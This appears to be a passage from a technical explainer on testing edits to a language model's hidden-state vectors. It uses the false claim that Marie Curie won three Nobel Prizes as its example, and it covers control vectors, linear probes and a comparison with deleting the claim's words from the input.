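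| What to check | Example question | Result of a successful deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | How many Nobel Prizes does the text say she won? | It doesn't say |
| A consequence | Does the text imply that she won more than Linus Pauling? | No |
| The other claim | Where was she born, according to the text? | Warsaw |
| No added denial | Does the text say that she did not win three? | No |

Because Curie is famous, a model might answer from memory, saying "Warsaw" after an edit that destroyed the birthplace, or "two" while the text's false claim was still in its hidden states. The editor should therefore repeat the test with an invented person. With ordinary first names and no biography, GPT-J identified the person's occupation only 5% of the time, so correct answers beyond that 5% had to come from the text or the edit.

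The model's probabilities are more informative than its answers alone. If the model gives "three" a probability of 0.90 after the original sentence, 0.05 after the short one and 0.20 after the edit, then the edit has moved the probability (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 82%, of the way from its original value to its value for the short sentence. The probability of "Warsaw" should stay close to its value for the short sentence.

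The same vectors should also work on other wordings. "Three Nobel Prizes went to Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw" is a demanding case because the claim now comes first, so the vectors at "Warsaw" may contain some of it. Another good test adds a second person who also won three prizes. The edit should leave that person's prizes intact, which models' own "removed" tags often fail to do.

For a correction, the editor can borrow the idea of changing the next move. The model should answer "two" when asked for the number of prizes, "four" when asked to double it, and "one" when asked to subtract one. A vector that only promotes the word "two" would pass the first question and probably fail the others. (These questions also need an invented person, since the model could calculate from what it remembers about Curie.)

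Every test needs controls in which vectors of the same length replace the real ones at the same layers and positions. Random vectors show whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Vectors for other claims, such as "studied in Paris" or "won two Grammy Awards", show whether the effect is specific to this claim. The results from Qwen are a good reason to include both kinds. If the Grammy vector removes the claim about Nobel Prizes just as well, the original vector either represents awards in general or merely confuses the model.

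Finally, a linear probe trained to detect the claim should fail at the edited position and at every later token. If it succeeds at any of them, the model may still produce the claim when asked a question the editor didn't think of.

### Deleting the words instead

The obvious alternative is to delete "and won three Nobel Prizes" from the text and run the model again. This gives the exact hidden states of the shorter sentence, without any need to estimate vectors or measure side effects. It is also the standard for edits in the tests above.

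For this sentence, a left-to-right model doesn't have to run again, because the editor can discard the hidden states after "Warsaw". If the false claim comes first, the model has to reprocess everything after it, which takes little compute for a sentence but can take a lot for a long document.

Estimating a vector takes many runs on matched prompts, so it saves work only if the editor can reuse the vector many times. REMEDI's advantage over text, 98.2 to 80.2, doesn't change this, because the comparison was with adding a statement to the prompt, which may not affect the model's output. Deleting the claim avoids that problem by removing it from the model's input.

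A vector edit would still be useful when the text is unavailable, for example if someone stored only the vectors. It could also help when no words in the text state the false claim. Given a description of someone's work, GPT-J often assigned the person the wrong occupation, although the description contained no false phrase to delete. REMEDI raised its accuracy from 55% to 71% with the description still in the input. If a claim recurs in thousands of long documents that a model has already processed, editing them all with one reliable vector could take less computation than reprocessing them. The editor would still have to check the vector on a sample of those documents by deleting the claim's words and running the model again.
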